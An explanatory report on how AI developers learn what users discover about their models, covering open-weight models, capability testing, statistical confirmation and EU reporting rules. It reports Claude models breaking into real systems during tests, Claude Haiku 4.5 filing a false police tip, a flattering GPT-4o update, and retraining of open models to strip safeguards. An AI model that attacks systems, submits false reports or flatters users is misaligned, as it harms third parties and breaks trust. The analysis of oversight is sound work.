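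The companies have reasons for withholding details. In the biology cases, Anthropic left out the names of institutions and countries, and some research details. It explained that the people involved are working scientists, that it doesn't claim they meant harm, and that identifying them could put them in danger. Publishing the research techniques could also help others misuse them. Google withheld the name of the software with the flaw, presumably to protect people who use it. A developer could still let an independent auditor read the transcripts in confidence and confirm what the model did.

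Even the developer may not know how much harm an operation caused. OpenAI thought one romance scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it relied mainly on what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT and couldn't verify their figures.

Anthropic says that it picked the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, so they show what some attackers have achieved but not how often attackers achieve it. Commercial interests may also influence which cases companies choose and how they present them. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) warns of autonomous attacks and also promotes Google's security product. Anthropic imposed data retention on customers of its strongest models three months before it concluded from its biology cases that developers need to retain data. OpenAI benefits if the public believes that its models give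 criminals nothing new. This doesn't make the cases false, but it is a reason to trust the companies' descriptions of events more than their general conclusions.

A developer could use the overlap between two sources of leads to roughly estimate how many operations it has missed. Suppose its software detects 40 operations and outside tips reveal 30, including 6 that the software had already found. The tips then included 6 of the software's 40 cases, or 15%. If they also included 15% of all operations, the total would be 30 / 0.15 = 200. The developer would know of 64 and have missed 136.

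The estimate assumes that the two sources are independent, but careful attackers probably avoid both, so the true number would be higher. It also leaves out people who run downloaded models on their own machines.

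## Models whose weights are public

Investigators can read conversations and ban accounts only on services their company runs. But anyone can download an open-weight model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and run the model on their own machine. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, and OpenAI has released two under the name gpt-oss.

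### What the developer gives up

When someone runs a downloaded model, the developer receives neither the prompts nor the answers, so it has no logs to search. It doesn't know who the user is and can't ask them how a technique worked. It also doesn't know which versions people are using, because users can retrain the model or connect it to their own tools. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

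A developer can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights. OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users within days of releasing it, but couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open models. People were downloading that model over three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If OpenAI had found a dangerous ability in gpt-oss-120b, it could have changed its next model but not the copies people already had.

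Contracts can hide much of a closed model's traffic too, but the developer can change those terms for its next model, as Anthropic did.

### What the developer can still see

| Source | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own hosted service | Prompts and answers, within its terms | Everyone who runs the model elsewhere |
| Download counts | Interest in the model | Whether anyone runs it, and for what |
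| Published fine-tunes (retrained copies) | Modified weights, often with test scores | Versions that companies keep to themselves |
| Code repositories | Tools and harnesses that people build for the model | How well they work in private use |
| Papers | Methods and measurements in detail | Work that nobody publishes |
| Forum posts | Early reports of surprising results | Users who keep quiet |
| Data from companies that host the model | Amount of use, sometimes by broad category | Usually the text itself, and all use on private machines |

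Download counts are the easiest of these measures to find, but they are easy to misread. A hosting company may download a model once and answer millions of requests with it. An automated test that downloads the model every hour could add about 720 downloads a month without anyone asking the model a question. Lambert, who maintains a public collection of measurements of open-model adoption, calls all existing ones "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026).

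*Silent Brothers* is a rare study of models on private machines. For the study, SentinelLABS and the company Censys scanned the internet for 293 days and found 175,108 machines in 130 countries running Ollama, a program for using models locally. Machines on home and telecom networks stored more models than average but were less likely to be running one, which is further evidence that people download models they seldom use. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. The scan found only machines whose owners had opened them to the internet, so the true number of users must be higher.

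The sources also differ on which models are most popular. Meta's Llama was the most common family in the scan, but on the OpenRouter marketplace, DeepSeek's open models processed 3.6 times as much text as Llama in the year to November 2025. One likely reason is that DeepSeek's main models are too large for most home computers. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 22.0% of this year's scientific papers that used a single family of models, and gpt-oss in only 0.7%. If OpenAI looked only at papers, it would conclude that hardly anyone used gpt-oss.

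### OpenRouter's study of 100 trillion tokens

Hosting companies can measure actual use. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyses records of over 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, focusing on the 13 months to November 2025. The researchers, who work at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, could see which model handled each request and how long the text was, but not the text itself. To learn what people used the models for, OpenRouter's software read up to the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25% of prompts and sorted them into categories from a Google list. The users had agreed to this in return for a discount.

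Open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens by late 2025. Roleplay accounted for about 52% of their tokens and programming for 15–20%. Among Chinese open models, programming and technology together made up 39% of tokens and roleplay 33%.

Like OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, this one used fixed categories, so it can't reveal a new ability. Its roleplay category also includes everything that Google's software labels as adult. People with confidential work were probably less likely to accept the discount. OpenRouter attracts customers who like to switch between models, and its data leaves out companies that buy from one developer or run models on their own servers. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that small models' share of use on OpenRouter fell but their total use may have grown, because people often run these models themselves.

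The study described a share of roughly 30% for open models as an equilibrium, but it didn't last. SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026), an automated summary of a Hugging Face post, reports that the share rose from 26.8% to 71.7% in the year to November 2026. The investor Tunguz had found a share of 69.1% in June. OpenRouter has also grown. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports 210 trillion tokens for the week ending 22 November, more than twice the total in the whole study.

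Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports a lower share on Vercel's AI Gateway, where open models handled 56% of tokens in August. OpenRouter's share was already higher in June, so growth over time doesn't explain the gap. The two services probably have different kinds of customers. Token share also overstates open models' share of spending. SnipVote puts their average price at a quarter of that of closed models, so 71.7% of tokens would account for only about 39% of spending.

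Anyone can reuse the data on usage volume in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. A developer that saw a sudden rise in the use of an old model might suspect that users had found something new to do with it, but would need the users' prompts or help to find out what.

### How Cursor improved Kimi K2.5

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 under a licence that allows commercial use. Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, compared several models and chose Kimi as the basis for its own, Composer 2. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor continued training Kimi, mostly on code, and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training rewards good solutions. The model attempted these tasks in the same harness that Cursor's customers use.

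On CursorBench, a test that Cursor builds from its engineers' coding sessions, the score rose from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2. The comparison favours Composer 2, because Cursor designed the test and trained the model in its own harness. But the 25-point gain is large, and Composer 2 also did well on public tests.

It is less clear whether Cursor brought out an ability that Kimi already had or added a new one. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base, and that the rest was Cursor's own training. Cursor also measured the model's average result and its best result over several attempts. If training had only made the model better at picking solutions it could already find, the average would have risen while the best result stayed much the same. Both rose, which suggests that the model learned to solve new problems.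 The result gave Moonshot more evidence of what a well-funded company could turn its model into than of a hidden ability that its own tests had missed.

Cursor launched Composer 2 in March without mentioning Moonshot's model Kimi. VentureBeat reports that within hours an X user called Fynn routed the tool's traffic through their own server and found a model name that began with "kimi-k2p5-rl". Fynn's post about it got 2.6 million views, and Cursor confirmed the connection the same day. On 20 March, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, as part of an authorised commercial partnership.

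Given the partnership, Moonshot may already have known that Cursor was using Kimi, but there is no public record of when it learned how much Cursor had improved the model. It could have read the details in Cursor's technical report. The public found out about Kimi's role through an oversight, since Cursor had blocked this kind of interception with its previous model and soon blocked it again. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that can show whether one model descends from another, but the tests that compare weights don't help when a company keeps its modified version on its own servers.

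### OpenAI's tests before releasing gpt-oss

A developer can't recall an open model, so it has more reason to test beforehand what users could turn it into. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that such tests should include modifications that a malicious user could feasibly make. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain how OpenAI retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but not enough to train a comparable model from scratch.

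OpenAI researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests, until it almost never refused. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and data from experts, and another on 264 practice hacking challenges. The biology version improved substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. It beat OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI considered below its "High" danger threshold, by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. In outside tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3. The hacking version hardly improved, and without hints it solved none of the exercises in a simulated network. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High threshold in either field.

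Wallace and colleagues also tried giving the model more attempts. In biology, having many copies answer a question and taking the most common answer didn't help. In hacking, they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them at least once.

Two months after the release, outsiders showed that giving the model many attempts could help a great deal in another field. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) describes a method that has gpt-oss-120b write up to 5,000 programs for each part of a problem and then chooses which to submit. The method reached a gold-medal score on the problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, within the contest's submission limits. Scores rose steadily with the number of programs. This is consistent with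 OpenAI's results, because a computer can check a program by running it but can't easily check an answer about laboratory work. OpenAI had no logs of these experiments, but it could learn the result and the method from the paper.

OpenAI's tests probably underestimated what some users could do. Wallace and colleagues say that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and that more elaborate harnesses might have raised the scores. OpenAI also assumed that an attacker couldn't afford to train such a model from scratch, but Cursor says it used about three times as much computing on Composer 2 as had gone into the base model. Few criminals have such resources, though some governments do.

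Even so, as far as Casper and colleagues knew, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it in this way before release.

### Other substitutes for logs

A developer can offer a model through its own service before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages so the developer can watch for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. Z.ai did something similar with Ox Alpha, which ran on OpenRouter for six days before Z.ai released the weights. Six days is long enough to collect many prompts but probably too short for users to develop a harness like Cloudflare's.

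Developers of open models can also learn from closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an estimate by Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by about four months. Before releasing an open model, a developer could therefore test it for capabilities that users have recently discovered in the best closed models.

After release, hosting companies are the best placed to help a developer learn what users discover about its model. Fireworks, for example, hosted both Cursor's reinforcement learning and its use of Kimi. A developer could ask hosts to report how many customers retrain its model and which kinds of task improve most, and to pass on a customer's technique if the customer agrees. Many customers would refuse, because the developer might use the technique in a competing product. There is no public evidence that any host passes capability findings to developers.

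A developer could also pay outside groups to keep testing a model as tools improve. These groups can download the weights, so they don't need special access or an exemption from the terms of use. The developer could ask them to publish harmless findings and report dangerous ones privately.

### Whether open release brings in more findings

Many outsiders already do such work without being asked. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* found that 44.0% of this year's papers on a single family of models used an open-weight one, and 87.2% of papers comparing several families used open-weight models at least in part. Researchers can retrain these models, remove their safeguards and examine their internal workings without asking permission, and others can repeat the experiments. Outsiders can learn more from the gpt-oss result than from the higher score OpenAI has claimed for its own system in the same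 programming olympiad, because OpenAI has not disclosed that system's method or how much computing it used.

A developer may hear of more findings about an open model than about a closed one. In the earlier hypothetical example, the developer of a closed model can see 600 of its users' 1,000 findings, and its channels bring in 60. If the weights were public, perhaps only 200 findings would occur on the developer's own service, and the same channels would bring in 20. The developer would still hear of more than 60 in total if outsiders published more than 80 of the other 800 and its staff noticed half of those.

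But the published findings would not be representative because, as with public posts, companies and criminals would mostly keep quiet about what they found. The developer of an open model also has no logs to search for these unpublished findings.

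## Confirming a finding and putting it to use

When a user reports a surprising ability, the developer's staff need to check whether the model can do what the user says, how often it succeeds and whether the result is new. They can then decide who needs to know and whether to change a safeguard, a risk assessment or a product.

### Preparing the test

Staff should begin by merging duplicates. Two reports describe the same finding if one trick explains both, even when the prompts have no wording in common. If ten people report that the model reads old handwriting better when they enlarge the page, staff should count that as one finding. They should still record who made each report, when, and through which channel, because they can use the overlap between channels to estimate how many findings they have missed.

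To confirm a finding, developers need the transcript and the settings, including any standing instructions and how much reasoning the model was allowed. They also need to know how many attempts failed. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts, so a user who sends in one good answer may have got it only by trying many times.

A developer testing a user's finding should use the same model version the user had. A developer that keeps old versions can do this long after the user's product has changed. The developer should also switch off any internal experiments. In spring 2026, one such experiment hid a Claude Code bug from Anthropic's engineers.

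Once staff can reproduce the result, they can change one detail at a time to learn what it depends on. Anthropic did this after Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error made this untrue. Claude might therefore have attacked only because it believed nothing was real. To test this, Anthropic edited a transcript to give the model stronger reasons to think the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it recognised that real harm had become more likely. For a capability finding, staff could similarly remove the user's hints one by one until the model stops succeeding.

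### Six successes in twenty

Suppose a user reports a prompt that helps the model solve a puzzle it usually fails. Staff run the puzzle 20 times with the user's prompt and 20 times with a plain one. The model succeeds 6 times (30%) with the user's prompt and once (5%) with the plain one.

To see how easily luck could produce this gap, assume that the prompt makes no difference. The seven successes would then be scattered at random over the 40 runs. The chance that at least six of them fall among the 20 runs with the user's prompt is:

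[C(20,6) × C(20,1) + C(20,7)] / C(40,7) = 4.6%

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If staff had no reason to expect the prompt to help rather than hurt, they should also count equally lopsided results in the other direction, which doubles the figure to 9.1%. The result is promising but not conclusive.

It also leaves the size of the improvement very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 15% to 52% with the user's prompt and about 1% to 24% without it. Suppose staff ran each prompt 100 times and got the same percentages. If the prompts worked equally well, a gap that large would appear by luck less than once in 100,000 such tests, and the improvement would probably be between 15 and 35 percentage points. The extra runs cost little for a short puzzle, but for an agent that works for hours on each attempt, they may cost more than the finding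 is worth.

Developers that test many reports also need a stricter standard, because most reports are false alarms. If staff test 100 worthless prompts and accept any result that luck would produce less than 5% of the time, up to about five will pass. A second test on new puzzles would remove nearly all of these and show whether a prompt helps with puzzles of this kind or only with the one the user tried.

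### Choosing a fair comparison

A fair comparison gives the plain prompt the same computing resources as the user's technique. Suppose the technique has the model write ten answers and choose the best, and that it succeeds 30% of the time. If the model solves the puzzle 5% of the time with the plain prompt, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer about 40% of the time. If a computer can check the answers, trying the plain prompt ten times would beat the technique. The user would have discovered only that more computing time helps, which the developer probably already knew.

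Staff should also try the technique on an older model. If the older model improves as much, the developer may have underestimated every model it still sells. If the older model stays at 5%, the technique probably brings out an ability in the new model that the older one lacks. A new model that already reaches 30% with a plain prompt doesn't need the technique.

They then need to check whether the answer was already public. OpenAI's staff skipped this step when they presented solutions to Erdős problems that GPT-5 had found in the literature as new. Searching for the answer is a good start, but the model may have learned it in training from a page that is hard to find, so staff can also change the numbers in a problem or give the model problems written after its training ended. A model that only remembers the published answer will usually do much worse on these.

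Finally, staff should check whether the developer already knew about the finding. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* should make this easier for findings about large-scale risks. Under the code, the reports that companies send to the EU's AI Office must include all relevant test results, an explanation of how testers elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A developer can compare a user's result with this dated record instead of relying on its staff's memory.

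### Estimating what the channels missed

The overlap method for estimating undetected malicious operations also works for capability findings. Suppose one channel brings in 20 confirmed findings and another brings in 15, including 5 that the first channel also caught:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 5 = 60

If one source yields 20 findings and another yields 15, with 5 in common, the developer knows of 20 + 15 − 5 = 30. The estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60, so the developer has missed about 30. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, release them, and count how many in the next catch have marks.

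With only five shared findings, the estimate is very rough. A common correction for small numbers lowers it to 55, with a standard error of about 14, so the true total could plausibly be anywhere from just over the 30 known findings to about 80. The estimate also depends on merging duplicates correctly. If staff miss two pairs of matching reports, the overlap falls from five to three and the estimate rises to 100. If they wrongly merge two pairs, the overlap rises to seven and the estimate falls to 43.

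A more serious problem is that most channels pick up the same popular findings. Suppose users have made 200 findings, of which 20 are popular and 180 obscure. Each of two channels picks up half of the popular ones and a twentieth of the obscure ones, or 10 + 9 = 19 findings. On average, the channels share 5 popular findings and 0.45 obscure ones. The formula then gives 19 × 19 / 5.45, or about 66, which is a third of the true total. The estimate is too low because the popular findings create most of the overlap, which makes both channels look more thorough than they are.

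The estimate can also be too high if two channels reach very different people. A bounty for security researchers and interviews with teachers might have no findings in common, and the formula would then divide by zero. Comparing three or more channels can expose such problems, because each pair should give roughly the same total. But no comparison can account for findings that no channel could have caught.

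Anthropic's search for the break-ins is a real example of overlapping searches, although it involved the company's own tests rather than discoveries by users. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August 2026, staff collecting material for METR noticed that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, for Claude to review. This scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

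For the first and last scans, the formula gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean that no incidents were missed. That is encouraging, but both scans looked for internet access and used AI to do much of the searching, so they may have missed the same incidents. They also covered only Anthropic's own records, so the estimate leaves out an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute had separately reported from its tests of Claude Mythos 5.

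### When a finding reopens a risk assessment

Most findings don't require a new risk assessment. A better way to mark essays, for example, may be very useful to teachers, but it doesn't make a cyberattack more likely. A finding matters for risk if it contradicts something the developer relied on when deciding that the model was safe enough to sell.

Measure 7.6 of the European code turns this into a rule. A company must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its argument for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues give examples of such grounds, several of which could cover a user's discovery:

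- A condition occurs that the company had said would invalidate its argument.
- The model's capabilities change materially, for instance because it has new tools or more computing time.
- People start using the model in materially different ways.
- Something suggests that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

A clever prompt may show that a company had underestimated its model all along, so the last example leaves the company little room to argue that the model's capabilities haven't changed. Serious incidents and near misses with a similar model also count, so a company may have to act on what happened with a competitor's model.

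A company can start with a few quick tests, then broaden the assessment, and repeat the whole process if its argument no longer holds. When a discovery calls for an update, the code requires it within a "reasonable" time after the company becomes aware of the grounds for it, with no fixed deadline. If the company changes the model itself, it must finish the new assessment before it releases the change. So a company that wants to add a powerful tool must assess the risk first, but if a customer connects the same tool, the model can stay on sale while the company investigates. After confirming an update, the company has five business days to give the AI Office access to it.

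The code also requires an updated report at least every six months for a company's most capable models. These updates could include findings that built up without anyone treating them as urgent. But a company is exempt if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools haven't changed since the last report, and a company that hasn't heard about its users' discoveries may honestly believe that nothing has changed. A company is also exempt if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model.

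METR's template safety framework is a little broader. Its imaginary developer repeats the full assessment if its judgement that the risk is acceptable changes materially, or if the assumptions behind that judgement do. It also runs lighter tests during development, for example whenever effective compute doubles or before it gives the model new tools.

Suppose again that the developer's testers got 40% on the template's hacking challenges, below its 50% danger threshold, and that the model then solves 22 of 40, or 55%, with a customer's better tools. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 69%, so the true rate may still be below the threshold. But if all rates seemed equally likely beforehand, there is about a 74% chance that the true rate is above it. The code requires reasonable grounds, not proof, so the developer should start its reassessment while it runs more challenges.

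Anthropic's own policy relies more on a timetable. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). An October 2024 version of the policy had a rule well suited to users' discoveries: Anthropic had to reassess a model once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Fixed intervals don't depend on a user's report reaching the right person, but they can leave a dangerous finding waiting for months unless the developer acts on urgent ones separately.

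A convincing finding from a user could undermine a specific claim in a developer's risk report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that they may be stronger than Anthropic believes. The report also includes updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, so anyone comparing ratings over time has to check whether the model's measured abilities changed or the company moved the threshold.

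There appears to be no public case in which users' findings led a developer to raise a model's published danger rating. Even Amazon's report about Fable 5 didn't do so, because Anthropic concluded that the model was no better at hacking than the company had thought. But users did prompt a correction to Arena's rankings, which measure how much visitors like a model's answers. In April 2025, after people noticed that the Llama 4 model on Arena differed from the one Meta had released, Arena tested the released version as well. It ranked 32nd, whereas the customised version had ranked second.

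### Who must know, and how quickly

A confirmed finding is of little use until it reaches the people who can act on it. For example, a new way of finding software flaws matters to the people who set safeguards, the people who assess risk and perhaps the makers of the affected software. The European code encourages companies to separate some of these roles. One way to satisfy it is to appoint a senior manager for risk assessment who isn't also responsible for research or products. This makes the manager more independent, but product staff, who probably hear from users most often, then need a reliable way to pass findings on.

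If a model contributes to a serious incident, the company must send the AI Office an initial report within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These deadlines apply to a capability finding only if someone has already used the capability to do serious harm. They start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company that takes months to notice an incident can still report it on time.

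A false police tip from one of Anthropic's models shows how long it can take to notice what a model has done. On 18 July 2026, with no user involved, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the message, in which Claude claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the scene. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms.

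Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and informed the police nine days after that, on 7 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in their own records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Almost 90% of the delay came before Anthropic knew anything had happened, so faster notification would have helped only a little. A person using Claude might have seen the false message and complained the next day, but nobody was watching this task.

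The case also shows that what a search finds depends on what it is looking for. Anthropic found the tip 19 days after it published the results of its scan of 481 million transcripts. The scan was meant to find incidents as serious as the break-ins, and Anthropic considers the tip and similar cases much less severe, so the tip doesn't contradict those results. Anthropic still briefed the White House on the cases involving American government websites and notified each agency.

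Evidence can also be lost when detection is slow. Many API logs disappear after 30 days, so a developer that took 72 days to notice a customer's discovery might have nothing left to reproduce it from. Samwald and colleagues note that information about a serious incident may be lost or overwritten before the company learns of the incident. They therefore ask companies to document such information in advance and to keep what they gather for at least five years, but there is no equivalent rule for harmless capability findings.

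### How techniques enter guides, products and training

A developer can also recommend a confirmed technique to customers, build it into a product, or train the next model to use it without being asked. Even if users found a technique before it appeared in a product, the developer may have had the same idea independently, though outsiders often assume otherwise. The best evidence that users influenced the product is a statement that credits them or a record of how the idea reached the company.

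Step-by-step prompting is the best-known example. In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that models solved more problems when the prompt included worked examples with the reasoning written out. A few months later, Kojima and colleagues found that adding one sentence to the prompt could have a similar effect. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before it answers.

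The order of events doesn't prove that the prompts led to the training. Researchers at OpenAI had trained models on written-out solutions to arithmetic problems in 2021, before either paper appeared. But Wei moved to OpenAI in 2023 and is a credited contributor to o1, and OpenAI used the term "chain of thought" from his paper. This is good evidence that published research on prompting influenced the training, though the connection is a researcher OpenAI hired, not reports from ordinary users.

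OpenAI's August 2025 prompting guide for GPT-5 is much better evidence that a customer's findings reached a developer. It credits Cursor, which tested the model before its release, and describes how Cursor changed its prompts. GPT-5 wrote long status messages but terse code, sometimes with single-letter variable names. Cursor lowered the setting for answer length and separately told the model to write clear, detailed code. Cursor also found that an instruction to gather information thoroughly, which had helped older models, made GPT-5 search too much on small tasks, so it softened the wording.

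Cursor's experience clearly influenced the guide. But the guide gives no success rates from before and after the changes, so readers can't tell how much each one helped. It also doesn't show that OpenAI trained later models differently because of these changes.

Cowork, which Anthropic launched in January 2026, has a similar origin. It lets people do office work, such as organising files or turning notes into a report, with much of what Claude Code can do but without a programmer's tools. Anthropic said it had expected people to use Claude Code for programming, and that it built Cowork after they began using it for almost everything else. Cherny's examples included planning holidays, making slides and cancelling subscriptions.

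This influence is documented, because Anthropic itself has said that users' behaviour was the reason for the product. The company mainly learned that people wanted to use the model this way. It didn't publish measurements showing that users had found abilities its tests had missed. Its own staff outside engineering had also been using Claude Code for their work, so outsiders can't tell how much of the idea came from customers.

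When a developer trains a model to use a technique, prompts that ask for that technique may become useless. OpenAI advises customers not to tell its reasoning models to think step by step, because the models already do. In 2025 Ethan Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School found that such instructions had little benefit for these models and made their answers take longer.

A developer needs to retest confirmed techniques on each new model, both with and without the user's prompt. Suppose a prompt raised one model's success rate from 5% to 30%, and the next model scores 60% with or without it. The prompt no longer helps, but the ability it revealed has become twice as reliable. A developer that recorded only the prompt's effect would see the gain fall from 25 points to zero, and might wrongly conclude that the original finding no longer mattered.
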